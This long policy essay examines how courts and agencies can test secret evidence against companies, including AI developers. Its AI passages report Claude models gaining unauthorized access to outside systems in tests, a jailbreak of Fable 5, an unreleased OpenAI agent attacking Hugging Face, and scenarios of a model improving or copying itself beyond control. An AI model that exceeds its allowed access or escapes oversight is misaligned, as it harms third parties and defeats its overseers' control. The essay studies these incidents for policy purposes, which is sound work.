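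A special advocate can show that a fact is wrong, but that may not help if the dispute is about how much risk to accept and the judge defers to the minister. In *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2024), the investment group LetterOne challenged a requirement to sell Upp, a fibre broadband start-up. LetterOne accepted that its ownership created a risk but argued for milder measures, such as government approval of Upp's directors and an independent auditor answerable to the government. Two special advocates represented it in closed session. Mrs Justice Farbey ruled against LetterOne in the High Court, holding that choosing measures to reduce a security risk involves questions of judgment that courts are not equipped to decide.

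FTDI, which is registered in Glasgow, designs chips for USB connections. In December 2021 a holding company backed by JAC Capital, a Chinese state-backed private equity firm, bought 80.2% of it. In May 2024 officials told the new owner of a risk that British chip technology would move to China. In August they added a second risk, that the owner could use its control to disrupt critical national infrastructure that relied on FTDI's products. For more information, they sent a link to a web page listing 13 broad sectors.

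The owner replied that it could not find any such infrastructure and asked officials for the gist of their concern. They gave no further detail, and in November the minister ordered the sale. His officials had advised him that the infrastructure risk justified the sale but that the technology risk, the only one the owner knew about when it first replied, did not.

In *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), the owner relied on *AF (No. 3)*, an earlier terrorism case that requires some people facing secret evidence to be given enough information to give "effective instructions" to their representatives. Mr Justice Butcher, in the High Court, held that the owner had received enough information even if that rule covers a forced sale, which he did not decide. He thought the owner's reply to the government showed this.

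A company's reply is weak evidence that it had adequate notice, because a company can nearly always write something in answer to a vague charge. FTDI's owner wrote that the company had very few British customers, did not control where its chips ended up and could not manipulate them once sold. Whether those points mattered might depend on which piece of infrastructure the government was worried about. In *Al Haramain*, the Treasury argued that the charity had guessed some of the reasons correctly, but the Ninth Circuit answered that a chance to guess does not replace notice.

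Butcher had read the secret file and heard the special advocates, so he may have had better reasons that he could not publish. The government had also agreed to release more material to the owner before another judge let it withhold the rest. Outsiders can't tell whether the advocates brought about that agreement, so the value of their work is hard to measure.

The judges tested the public part of the case in a more ordinary way, by letting the owner's lawyers cross-examine two officials about what they had known of the purchase in 2022. Such cross-examination is rare in this kind of case. Butcher also found that the minister's order lacked the adequate reasons that the Act requires, but did not cancel it.

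American courts have no general equivalent of the special advocate. Adding one would partly address the concern about secret evidence that Justice Gorsuch raised in the TikTok case, because somebody would at least argue for the company. It would help less when a company needs to explain how its own product works.

### Inspectors general and congressional committees

An inspector general is a watchdog who works inside a federal agency and can read its files and question its staff. An inspector general can therefore see more than a judge, who normally sees only what the agency puts in the record. An investigator can ask for the original intelligence report, compare it with the agency's summary and find out whether any analyst disagreed. This would help catch a mistake like the Pentagon's misreading of WuXi's ownership. But an investigation usually comes after the decision, when the company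 may already have lost its customers, and an inspector general can recommend that an agency change its decision but can't order it to.

Congressional committees can question officials before a decision, particularly when the government needs a new law. In a closed briefing, though, members mainly hear from officials who want to act, as they did before the TikTok votes. A committee could test the evidence better if it also asked an expert with a security clearance to argue the other side. The company would still learn only what the committee chose to publish.

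### Why AI evidence needs technical reviewers

Technical evidence about AI is especially hard to test in secret, because the people best able to spot an error often work for the company. They know how they trained a model, what tools it had during a test and which safeguards were switched on. Outsiders who lack those details can misread a test result or a log.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. An outside partner built all four tests, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released versions.

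If an intelligence agency had obtained only the log of one break-in, an analyst might conclude that the model had knowingly attacked a stranger's computer, or that Anthropic had told it to. An Anthropic engineer could explain the configuration mistake, but only after seeing the log. The engineer would also have a motive to prefer an innocent explanation, so an official could not accept that explanation on trust.

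Insiders also miss things. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in transcripts that the search had skipped, and Anthropic discovered the omission only when it was collecting material to share with METR, a research organization that assesses the dangers of AI models. Having to prepare the material for an outsider was enough to expose the gap before METR had examined anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

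METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to material the public could not read. For a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An outsider with both versions can judge whether the redactions mislead readers.

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called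 its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made those who saw them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could not have known this.

The terms of that review were a weakness because they let Anthropic redact any part of it or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed these terms and reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions at its request. They also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not check the report's claims against the underlying data.

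METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the danger that AI could automate AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other non-public data, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether it had, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

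A court or agency could adopt that last condition. An expert who had read a classified file could state publicly whether the unclassified evidence alone supports the government's conclusion, without revealing anything in the file. For DJI, such a statement would show whether the case against it depends on the redacted pages. METR made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the practice does not depend on one company's willingness to take part.

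METR's review is only partly comparable to a review of classified evidence, because METR was reading the company's own secrets and the company could correct METR's misunderstandings. In a national-security case, the expert would be reading the government's secrets, which the company could not help interpret. A suitable expert would also be hard to find, because many people with the right knowledge have worked for the developer or one of its rivals. If the government alone chose the expert, it could pick someone who already agreed with it.

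One partial remedy is to let the expert ask the company neutral questions before officials decide. The question "Who can change a model after you deliver it?" would have exposed the Pentagon's mistake about Claude without revealing any intelligence, since any careful buyer might ask it. A more specific question could reveal to the company what the government knows, so the expert would have to hide it among routine questions, or leave it out and tell the judge which fact nobody could check.

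## Could secret evidence about AI progress justify intervention?

In most of the cases so far, officials feared what a foreign government could make a company do. They could worry about a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, because its most dangerous model might be one that it has not released and that outsiders cannot examine. The developer would often hide evidence about such a model from competitors, and the government may classify what it learns.

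### What the evidence could show

Evidence about AI can concern capability (what a model can do), intent (what the people who control it plan to do with it) or speed (how soon better models will follow). A very capable model may be improving slowly, and a developer can make fast progress without planning any harm, so evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

Intelligence on foreign AI programs is most useful for judging intent. An intercepted message might reveal that a foreign army plans to use a model for cyberattacks, which no test of the model could show. Such messages are a weaker guide to capability, since their writers may have been boasting to their superiors. Purchases of chips and electricity give a rough idea of how fast a program is progressing.

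Officials sometimes publish a conclusion drawn from intelligence but withhold the evidence. In June 2026, intelligence agencies warned of AI-powered cyberattacks, writing that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They named no AI company, and readers could not tell whether the agencies had learned something about a foreign program or were extrapolating from American models.

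Government tests are the best evidence of capability, but each test covers only one version of a model. To estimate how fast AI is progressing, officials would have to test several versions under the same conditions.

A developer's confidential reports can provide more evidence of how fast AI is progressing, because the developer knows how much of its research its models do and how long each advance took. But the developer may understate its progress to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to impress investors. If officials rely on the developer's own report, the developer can at least explain what it wrote. It can't do this when they rely on another company's report, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

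Insiders can tell investigators what managers know and intend, and which documents to ask for. But an employee may see only one team's work or have a grievance. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for binding safety rules. They complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do.

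Outsiders may also learn about an unreleased model from the damage it causes. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model OpenAI had not released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI said it had been testing how well its models could carry out complex attacks. The incident was good evidence of what the models could do, but it gave little reason to think anyone at OpenAI meant to harm Hugging Face.

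It is especially hard to show that a model is speeding up its own improvement. Suppose a developer used to need eight months to produce a better model and now needs four. Its models may be doing more of the research, or it may have bought twice as many chips. Even if the models are responsible, the gain may happen only once, so officials would need signs that each improved model was shortening the next round of work. METR had extensive private data from Anthropic and still could not settle whether the July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. An intelligence analyst with one employee's account and a few test results would know much less.

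### What the government now tests in secret

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated June 2, 2026, President Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

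This was the Trump administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). But other agencies had done related work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024 for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear bomb.

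Governments have sensible reasons to classify such tests. A question about how to break into a military network might reveal a weakness in that network, and the correct answer to a question about bomb design may itself be secret. Developers could also train their models to pass a published test. But a company can't check whether officials ran a classified test properly or scored an answer correctly. Trump's order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and gives developers no right they could enforce in court.

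The order would help only a little if officials suspected that a model was improving itself, because it concerns cyber capabilities and its access period comes before a release. A developer that used a model only for its own research might therefore never offer it for testing. Participation is voluntary, and Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorize a mandatory license for new models.

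Companies may soon have to produce better evidence about the speed of AI progress, though only because they promised to. In September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). They agreed to adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and to accept independent audits (Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They then agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 (Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

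The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, co-leads the White House's AI task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reported. The director may therefore hear both what the agencies have learned in secret and what the developers choose to disclose.

### The December 2026 cryptography disclosures

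By the end of 2026, officials had acted on undisclosed AI results about cryptography, though not against a developer. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it.

That summer, Anthropic had published similar research. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. It also described a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

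Anthropic and OpenAI were more secretive about their next findings. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of the discoveries.

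The NSA had already called on December 2 for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies supported the call, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026). Officials were asking organizations to pay to replace their encryption because of results that almost nobody could read.

Officials also described the danger in two ways that day. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint notice with two other federal bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate, since a spy can store encrypted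 messages today and read them once an attack becomes practical. But a reader without the evidence could not tell whether officials meant this.

Evidence of this kind is easier to test than most secret evidence. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code to see whether it recovers the secret keys. If the December findings include such code, government mathematicians don't have to rely on the companies' word. A theoretical improvement is harder to check because, although software can verify a formal proof, an expert still has to check that the theorem means what its authors think it means.

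A valid attack shows what a model can do, but not how fast its successors will improve. The companies withheld the discovery dates, which made the pace of improvement especially hard for outsiders to judge. But two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, and that is a good reason to replace the affected cryptography soon.

The December case gives only limited support for intervening against a developer, because the companies supplied the evidence and agreed with the government's response. That response was mostly advice, which does not take anyone's property. To stop the companies from training models, the government would have had to show that the models were a continuing danger, and a flaw in old cryptography would not prove that.

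### Which powers could stop a training run

In a harder case, an American developer with no foreign owner is training an unreleased model. An employee has secretly told the government that the model now designs much of its own training, and that each round takes less time than the last. Classified tests of two earlier versions seem to support this. Officials want the company to stop training and want to keep the employee's account secret.

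The main powers would reach the company in the following ways.

| Power | What it covers | Why it may not stop the training |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS review | Foreign investment in American businesses | There is no foreign investment to block |
| TikTok law | Apps that a foreign adversary controls | No adversary controls the company, and it has not released the model |
| Supply-chain exclusion under sections 3252 and 4713 | Technology in government systems and contractors' work on them | The company loses sales but can keep training |
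| Defense Production Act | Production and resources for national defense | Officials would have to use a law about supply to keep chips idle |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Foreign threats, and property with a foreign interest | The threat and the property are both American |
| Export controls | Transfers abroad or to foreign nationals | American employees could continue the work |
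| Proposed AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdowns after certain serious incidents | It is a bill, and no such incident has happened |

If a developer had a foreign shareholder, CFIUS could review the shareholder's investment and recommend that the President order a sale, but the developer could keep training under its remaining owners. The supply-chain laws can apply to a developer with no foreign owner, as Anthropic's case showed. A large developer might pause training to keep its government contracts, but those laws would not let the government order it to stop.

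The Defense Production Act of 1950 probably comes closest. It lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defense, and make companies put defense contracts ahead of other work. Hegseth had threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude, but here the government would want a company to stop making something.

The government's lawyers could point to Commerce Department regulations under the Act, which list an order to stop producing an item as one kind of allocation. Such an order normally frees a scarce resource for a defense project. Officials could therefore tell a data center to run military work on chips that the developer was using, which might halt the training as a side effect. It would be much harder to persuade a judge that leaving the chips idle counts as allocating them. Before the President controls the general distribution of a material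 in the civilian market, he must also find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption.

The Act could be more useful for checking the employee's story. It lets the government demand records and make inspections as needed to carry out the Act. In 2023 President Biden used it to issue an order requiring developers to report large training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but he or a later president could issue another.

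The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is poorly suited to making an AI company stop training a model. The President must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. He can then block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Foreign investors in the developer might satisfy the second condition but not the first. If the secret evidence showed that foreign spies were copying the model, the President would have a better claim to emergency powers. He could then try to stop the transfer, but that would not justify making the company stop training.

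If no statute applied, the President would have to claim a power to act under the Constitution alone. President Truman tried this in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him, although he said soldiers needed the steel.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

In 2026, the government used export controls to force an American developer, Anthropic, to withdraw two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the letter restricting them on June 12. According to Anthropic's account, reported by Roll Call, Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find and exploit software flaws. The company learned of no other reason for the order.

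The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. It said the technique in the report exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. The government did not publish its account, so outsiders could not tell whether it had stronger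 evidence. Mayer Brown thought the public record partly supported the department's fear that foreign military intelligence services might use the models.

The legal basis was less secure. The department relied partly on its power over emerging technologies and partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Yet for years it had advised companies that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

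On June 26 the department exempted some trusted organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction. It ended the whole order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). The restrictions lasted 18 days, too short for a court to settle their legality.

The same tool would do less against a model still in training, because the model would have no customers to cut off. Barring foreign employees from the model could badly slow a company if they made up much of its research staff. But the remaining staff could continue the training, and the department would still have to explain how training a model inside the United States counts as an export.

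### Powers that Congress has considered

The clearest proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model. The power would apply after incidents such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Roll Call reported that a company that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day.

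This might not cover the developer in the scenario. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* described the power as applying to a *deployed* model that causes catastrophic harm. If loss of control also counts, the government might be able to act against an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment, as OpenAI's did. But a model that was improving quickly while obeying its developers would not yet have caused an incident. Much would depend on the detailed rules, which the bill leaves to the federal cybersecurity agency.

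Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In November, Representative Sara Jacobs, who had voted against the TikTok law after reviewing the intelligence, joined two colleagues in announcing a plan for AI safety legislation (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Late in the year, members of Congress were still working out what powers the government should have.

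Officials might not need any of these powers if the developer agreed to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI had cooperated closely with the government over the cryptography findings, and both had signed the accord. A company that pauses voluntarily has little to challenge in court. But it may feel pressured to agree if the officials making the request can also cancel contracts or restrict exports.

### What the company could demand

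If Congress passed a law allowing such an order, the developer would have little trouble showing a protected interest. An order to stop training would prevent it from using its own model and the computers it had paid for, a more direct loss than DJI's loss of customers.

The developer would then be entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, but that evidence might be almost useless. Officials could show Kaspersky and TikTok the foreign laws that worried them, but an American company's unreleased model would not involve any such law. Officials might also have to withhold dates and technical details to protect the employee. The developer could learn little more from their letter than that its model might be improving too fast.

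The order would then depend critically on classified evidence, and the D.C. Circuit has not decided whether due process allows that. Officials could avoid the problem by using their secret evidence only as a reason to investigate. If they demanded the training logs and based their decision on those, the developer could read and explain most of the evidence. The officials would have to request enough records to conceal what the employee had told them.

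Officials would also have to explain why they could not give the company notice first. Judges would probably accept specific facts, such as evidence that the company planned to finish the training run within days, or that managers were preparing to delete logs or move a copy of the model abroad. A general statement that AI progresses quickly would be closer to the argument that failed against Hesai, although the judges who upheld Anthropic's exclusion in September accepted a broader claim of urgency.

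### An illustrative calculation

The value of waiting for the company's reply depends on how often officials are wrong, how often a reply corrects them, and how much harm can happen in the meantime. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of real error rates.

In 100 hypothetical cases like the one above, the government's assessment is right in 80 and wrong in 20. If officials halt every training run immediately, without ever hearing from the companies, they make 20 mistakes. If they wait 14 days for a reply, they make eight mistakes instead of 20, but the 80 companies whose models are dangerous train for 14 more days. That adds 1,120 days of dangerous training, or about 93 for each mistake avoided.

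Let *W* be the harm from wrongly halting one company, and *D* the expected harm from letting one dangerous training run continue for 14 days. Waiting is better if

12 × *W* > 80 × *D*,

which means that *D* must be less than 15% of *W*. If a wrongful halt costs $500 million, officials should wait only if the expected harm from two more weeks of dangerous training is below $75 million. For a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, this corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 13,000. For a disaster that would cost $10 billion, it is about 1 in 130.

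The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions about error.

| Assumptions for 100 cases | Mistakes a reply corrects | Correct assessments | Wait if *D* is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 assessments wrong, as above | 12 | 80 | 15% of *W* |
| 50 wrong, and replies correct the same share | 30 | 50 | 60% of *W* |
| 5 wrong, and replies correct the same share | 3 | 95 | about 3% of *W* |
| 20 wrong, but the company can't see the key evidence | 2 | 80 | 2.5% of *W* |

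In the last row, the company can correct little because officials withheld the evidence, so the low number of corrections doesn't justify skipping the reply whenever evidence is secret. If a better summary or a lawyer with a security clearance raised the number of corrections from two to 12, waiting for the reply would be worth six times as much.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often these assessments are wrong. Officials may not learn this from experience either, because after they stop a training run, they may never find out whether it would have become dangerous. They could therefore overestimate their own accuracy for years.

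The calculation also assumes that the 14 days carry the same risk in every dangerous case. Waiting adds almost no risk if the model can't reach a dangerous stage for another month, but a two-week reply period could be useless if the next round of improvement ends in three days. A credible estimate of when the danger will begin may therefore matter more than a slightly lower error rate.

### A short pause with a prompt hearing

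Officials could also order a 14-day pause and hear from each company during it. If the hearings corrected the same 12 mistakes, those 12 companies could resume training after two weeks. None of the 80 dangerous training runs would continue during the pause. The 20 companies that officials had wrongly suspected would each lose 14 days, or 280 days in all.

Compared with waiting, the pause prevents 1,120 days of dangerous training but also 280 days of harmless training. It is better if a day of dangerous training does, on average, more than a quarter as much harm as a day of needless pause. Officials could meet that condition much more easily than they could justify an indefinite halt with no hearing.

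A pause is also easier to reverse than most of the government's other options. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from one of them. WuXi AppTec could not recover its customers so easily after the Pentagon listed it. A pause would still be expensive, because the company would probably have to keep paying for idle computers while its competitors continued.

American courts already have a similar procedure. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. It expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. An order to pause AI training could work in much the same way:

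1. Officials would show a judge the specific evidence that the training was dangerous and too urgent for notice.
2. The company would stop training but keep the model and its logs.
3. Within a day or two, officials would give it the unclassified reasons and questions that its engineers could answer.
4. A technical expert with a security clearance would compare the logs with the classified evidence.
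5. The judge would hold a hearing before the 14 days ended, and the pause would expire unless the government proved that it should continue.

The proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) would require a developer that received an order to preserve the model and its operating data. The government would then audit whether the developer had obeyed, but not whether the order was justified. If Congress also required an independent review of the order, the reviewer could use the preserved data to judge whether it was justified.

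The expiry date may be the hardest part to enforce. An official who has publicly warned of a catastrophe will be reluctant to let training resume, and can ask for another 14 days to study the logs. A judge should require new evidence for each extension. Otherwise the temporary order would become an indefinite halt, and the reasoning that justified it would no longer apply.

### Whether to act first

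The case for acting first is strongest if a model can shorten each round of its own development, because most of the dangerous progress could then happen in the last few days. A company can restart training after a mistaken pause, but a government may have no way to regain control of a model that has copied itself or spread beyond the developer. Warning the company could increase the danger if its managers rushed to finish. With the illustrative figures above, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster within two weeks would be too high to justify waiting.

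If a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster is enough to justify intervention, an official could act against almost any frontier developer at almost any time, because nobody can prove that the chance is lower. The size of the possible disaster can't substitute for evidence about the particular model. Secrecy makes this worse, because a company that can't see the evidence can't show that the official's estimate came from a misread test or an employee's guess.

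The government may also have other motives for stopping a company. In 2026 the Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk while arguing with it over contract terms. A president who could halt training on the basis of secret evidence could use that power to punish a critic or help a favored competitor. Even an honest official might stop the wrong company, because the government is more likely to get secret evidence about developers whose employees talk to it. The stopped company's competitors, including foreign ones, could then take the lead with models that officials know less about.

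These objections are much stronger against a long halt than against a pause of a few days. Secret evidence could justify a short pause if it gave specific reasons to expect serious harm before the company could reply, and if a judge reviewed it quickly. By the end of the pause, the company would have preserved its logs and an expert could have examined them, so the government would have little excuse for still relying mainly on evidence the company could not answer.

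Anthropic has supported a legal power to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A power to stop training would go further, since it would apply before the company had offered the model to anyone. Congress would have to decide what signs of danger inside a laboratory are serious enough to justify stopping training, preferably before officials had a particular company in mind.

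## What acting on secret evidence costs in public trust

If officials paused an AI developer's training run based on an employee's secret report, a judge and an expert might examine the evidence within days. Customers, voters and foreign governments might never see it, but officials would still want them to accept the decision. Here, a decision has legitimacy if people have good reason to accept it even though they can't check it themselves.

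### Legitimacy, legality and correctness

A decision is legitimate if the public has good reason to accept it. Officials can have the power to make a decision, follow the required procedure and be right about the facts without giving the public that reason. For example, the Pentagon may be right about DJI's contribution to the Chinese defense industry, but the public has little reason to believe the finding while every word of the explanation is blacked out. People can also have good reason to accept a decision that later proves wrong, if independent experts tested the evidence first and stated their doubts.

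A ban can be popular even if the public doesn't trust the evidence for it, because many people would support banning a company they already disliked. A paper from National Intelligence University (2023) argued that a democracy and its intelligence agencies need the public to have "knowledge, not just faith". Even when a file stays secret, the public can know who read it, whether anyone argued against it, and how often similar warnings have proved right.

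### What secrecy can cost

Secrecy makes errors harder to correct, and each error that becomes public casts doubt on decisions nobody can check. WuXi AppTec exposed the Pentagon's mistake about its ownership only because it could read the file. Anyone who learns of that mistake can reasonably wonder whether the files other companies can't read contain similar ones.

Secrecy can also hide a bad motive, even when the evidence is true. An official with damaging files on several companies could act only against the one that had criticized the government. Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, argued that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why courts must separate genuine security judgments from pretexts, which is much harder if the reasons are classified. Favoritism is equally hard to rule out when a president delays enforcing a law against one company, as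 President Trump did for TikTok.

If the government blacklists a firm soon after a public quarrel and keeps its reasons secret, other companies can't tell whether the firm's criticism was the cause. They may decide to keep quiet even if officials had an honest reason. They may also share less with the government, which gets much of its knowledge of unreleased AI models from developers who volunteer it. A developer has less reason to report a worrying test result if the result could end up in a secret file against it.

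Investors can plan around a published rule, such as a limit on foreign ownership, but not around a suspicion they have never heard of, so they may avoid harmless companies along with dangerous ones. If Washington asks an allied government to ban the same supplier, that government will have to give reasons to its own voters and courts.

Finally, after an unconvincing warning, people may not believe the next one, even if it is true. The officials who gave the first warning may have left office by then, so they have little incentive to consider this risk.

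### The accident report in *Reynolds*

In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, killing nine of the 13 people aboard. The widows of three civilians sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of surviving crew members. The Secretary of the Air Force formally claimed that the papers were privileged, according to the summary of the US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The government would not show the papers even to the trial judge, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

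The trial judge awarded the widows about $500,000 each in modern money because the government had refused to hand over the report, and an appeals court agreed, according to the ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book*. In March 1953 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and recognized the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence about "military matters which, in the interest of national security, should not be divulged". If the circumstances show a reasonable danger of exposing such matters, the judge should not insist on reading the evidence, even alone. The justices upheld the Air Force's claim without reading the report.

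In the company cases, the Pentagon gives the judge classified files to defend its decision. The state secrets privilege instead removes evidence from the lawsuit, so a person suing the government may lose the only proof of their claim. A company trying to prove that officials acted out of spite could face this problem if it needed their internal messages.

In 2000 an heir of one of the dead men read the accident report, which the Air Force had declassified. It mentioned "secret electronic gear" without giving details, and the rest described the negligence behind the crash. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that the base commander, the mechanics and the crew had all made mistakes, and that the secret project had nothing to do with the accident. The families called the Air Force's sworn statements false and asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case. The Court refused,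 and the families then sued for fraud on the court and lost.

The secret project was real, and an official in the early Cold War might have worried about any mention of it. But a judge could have crossed out the reference to the equipment and given the widows the rest. Instead, the Air Force's claim of secrecy kept evidence of its own negligence from them for half a century.

The government has since relied on the *Reynolds* privilege in at least 900 cases, by the Reporters Committee's count. The Court said a judge could accept a claim of privilege without reading the papers. One doubtful claim doesn't show that the others were doubtful, but it gives the public good reason to want a judge to read the papers first.

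### Iraq's aluminum tubes

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies argued over why Iraq was trying to buy more than 100,000 high-strength aluminum tubes. Some thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it for nuclear weapons. Others thought they were casings for ordinary artillery rockets.

In October 2002 the agencies set out their views in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for policymakers. Most called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The Department of Energy, where the government's centrifuge specialists worked, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were probably for rockets. Both explained their dissent in the estimate. The Energy Department still agreed, for other reasons, that Iraq was rebuilding the program.

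The dissenters had a good case, because international inspectors had found more than 66,000 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions at an Iraqi rocket plant in 1996. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an inquiry that President Bush ordered, found that analysts had in effect set this evidence aside by focusing on whether centrifuges *could* use the tubes. The analysts dismissed Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. The commission wrote that they had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved", since they took both confirming and contradictory facts as support for it.

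The Senate Intelligence Committee went through the technical arguments one at a time and published its findings in July 2004:

- **Material.** The estimate described the alloy as considerably more expensive than others that would do for rockets. American rocket engineers told the committee's staff that it was one of the cheapest choices.
- **Precision.** A CIA analyst said almost every country Iraq approached had replied that it could not make tubes to such exact specifications. When the staff asked for proof, he produced six intelligence reports. Only one showed any company saying this.
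- **Rocket expertise.** An Army intelligence center had judged the tubes "highly unlikely" to be for rockets. Its analyst had read none of the Energy Department's work and did not know the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq was copying, which used the same alloy.

The estimate also treated the high price Iraq would pay as a sign of the tubes' importance. But an American manufacturer had quoted the Energy Department a higher price than Iraq's, according to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*.

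Secrecy may have made the technical mistakes harder to catch. The CIA analyst said he had not told the American rocket engineers how thick the tubes' walls were, because the figure was classified above their clearance, but the engineers remembered receiving it. If he was right, secrecy rules kept a basic measurement from some of the people best able to interpret it. In any case, the CIA did not consult those engineers until January 2003, three months after the estimate.

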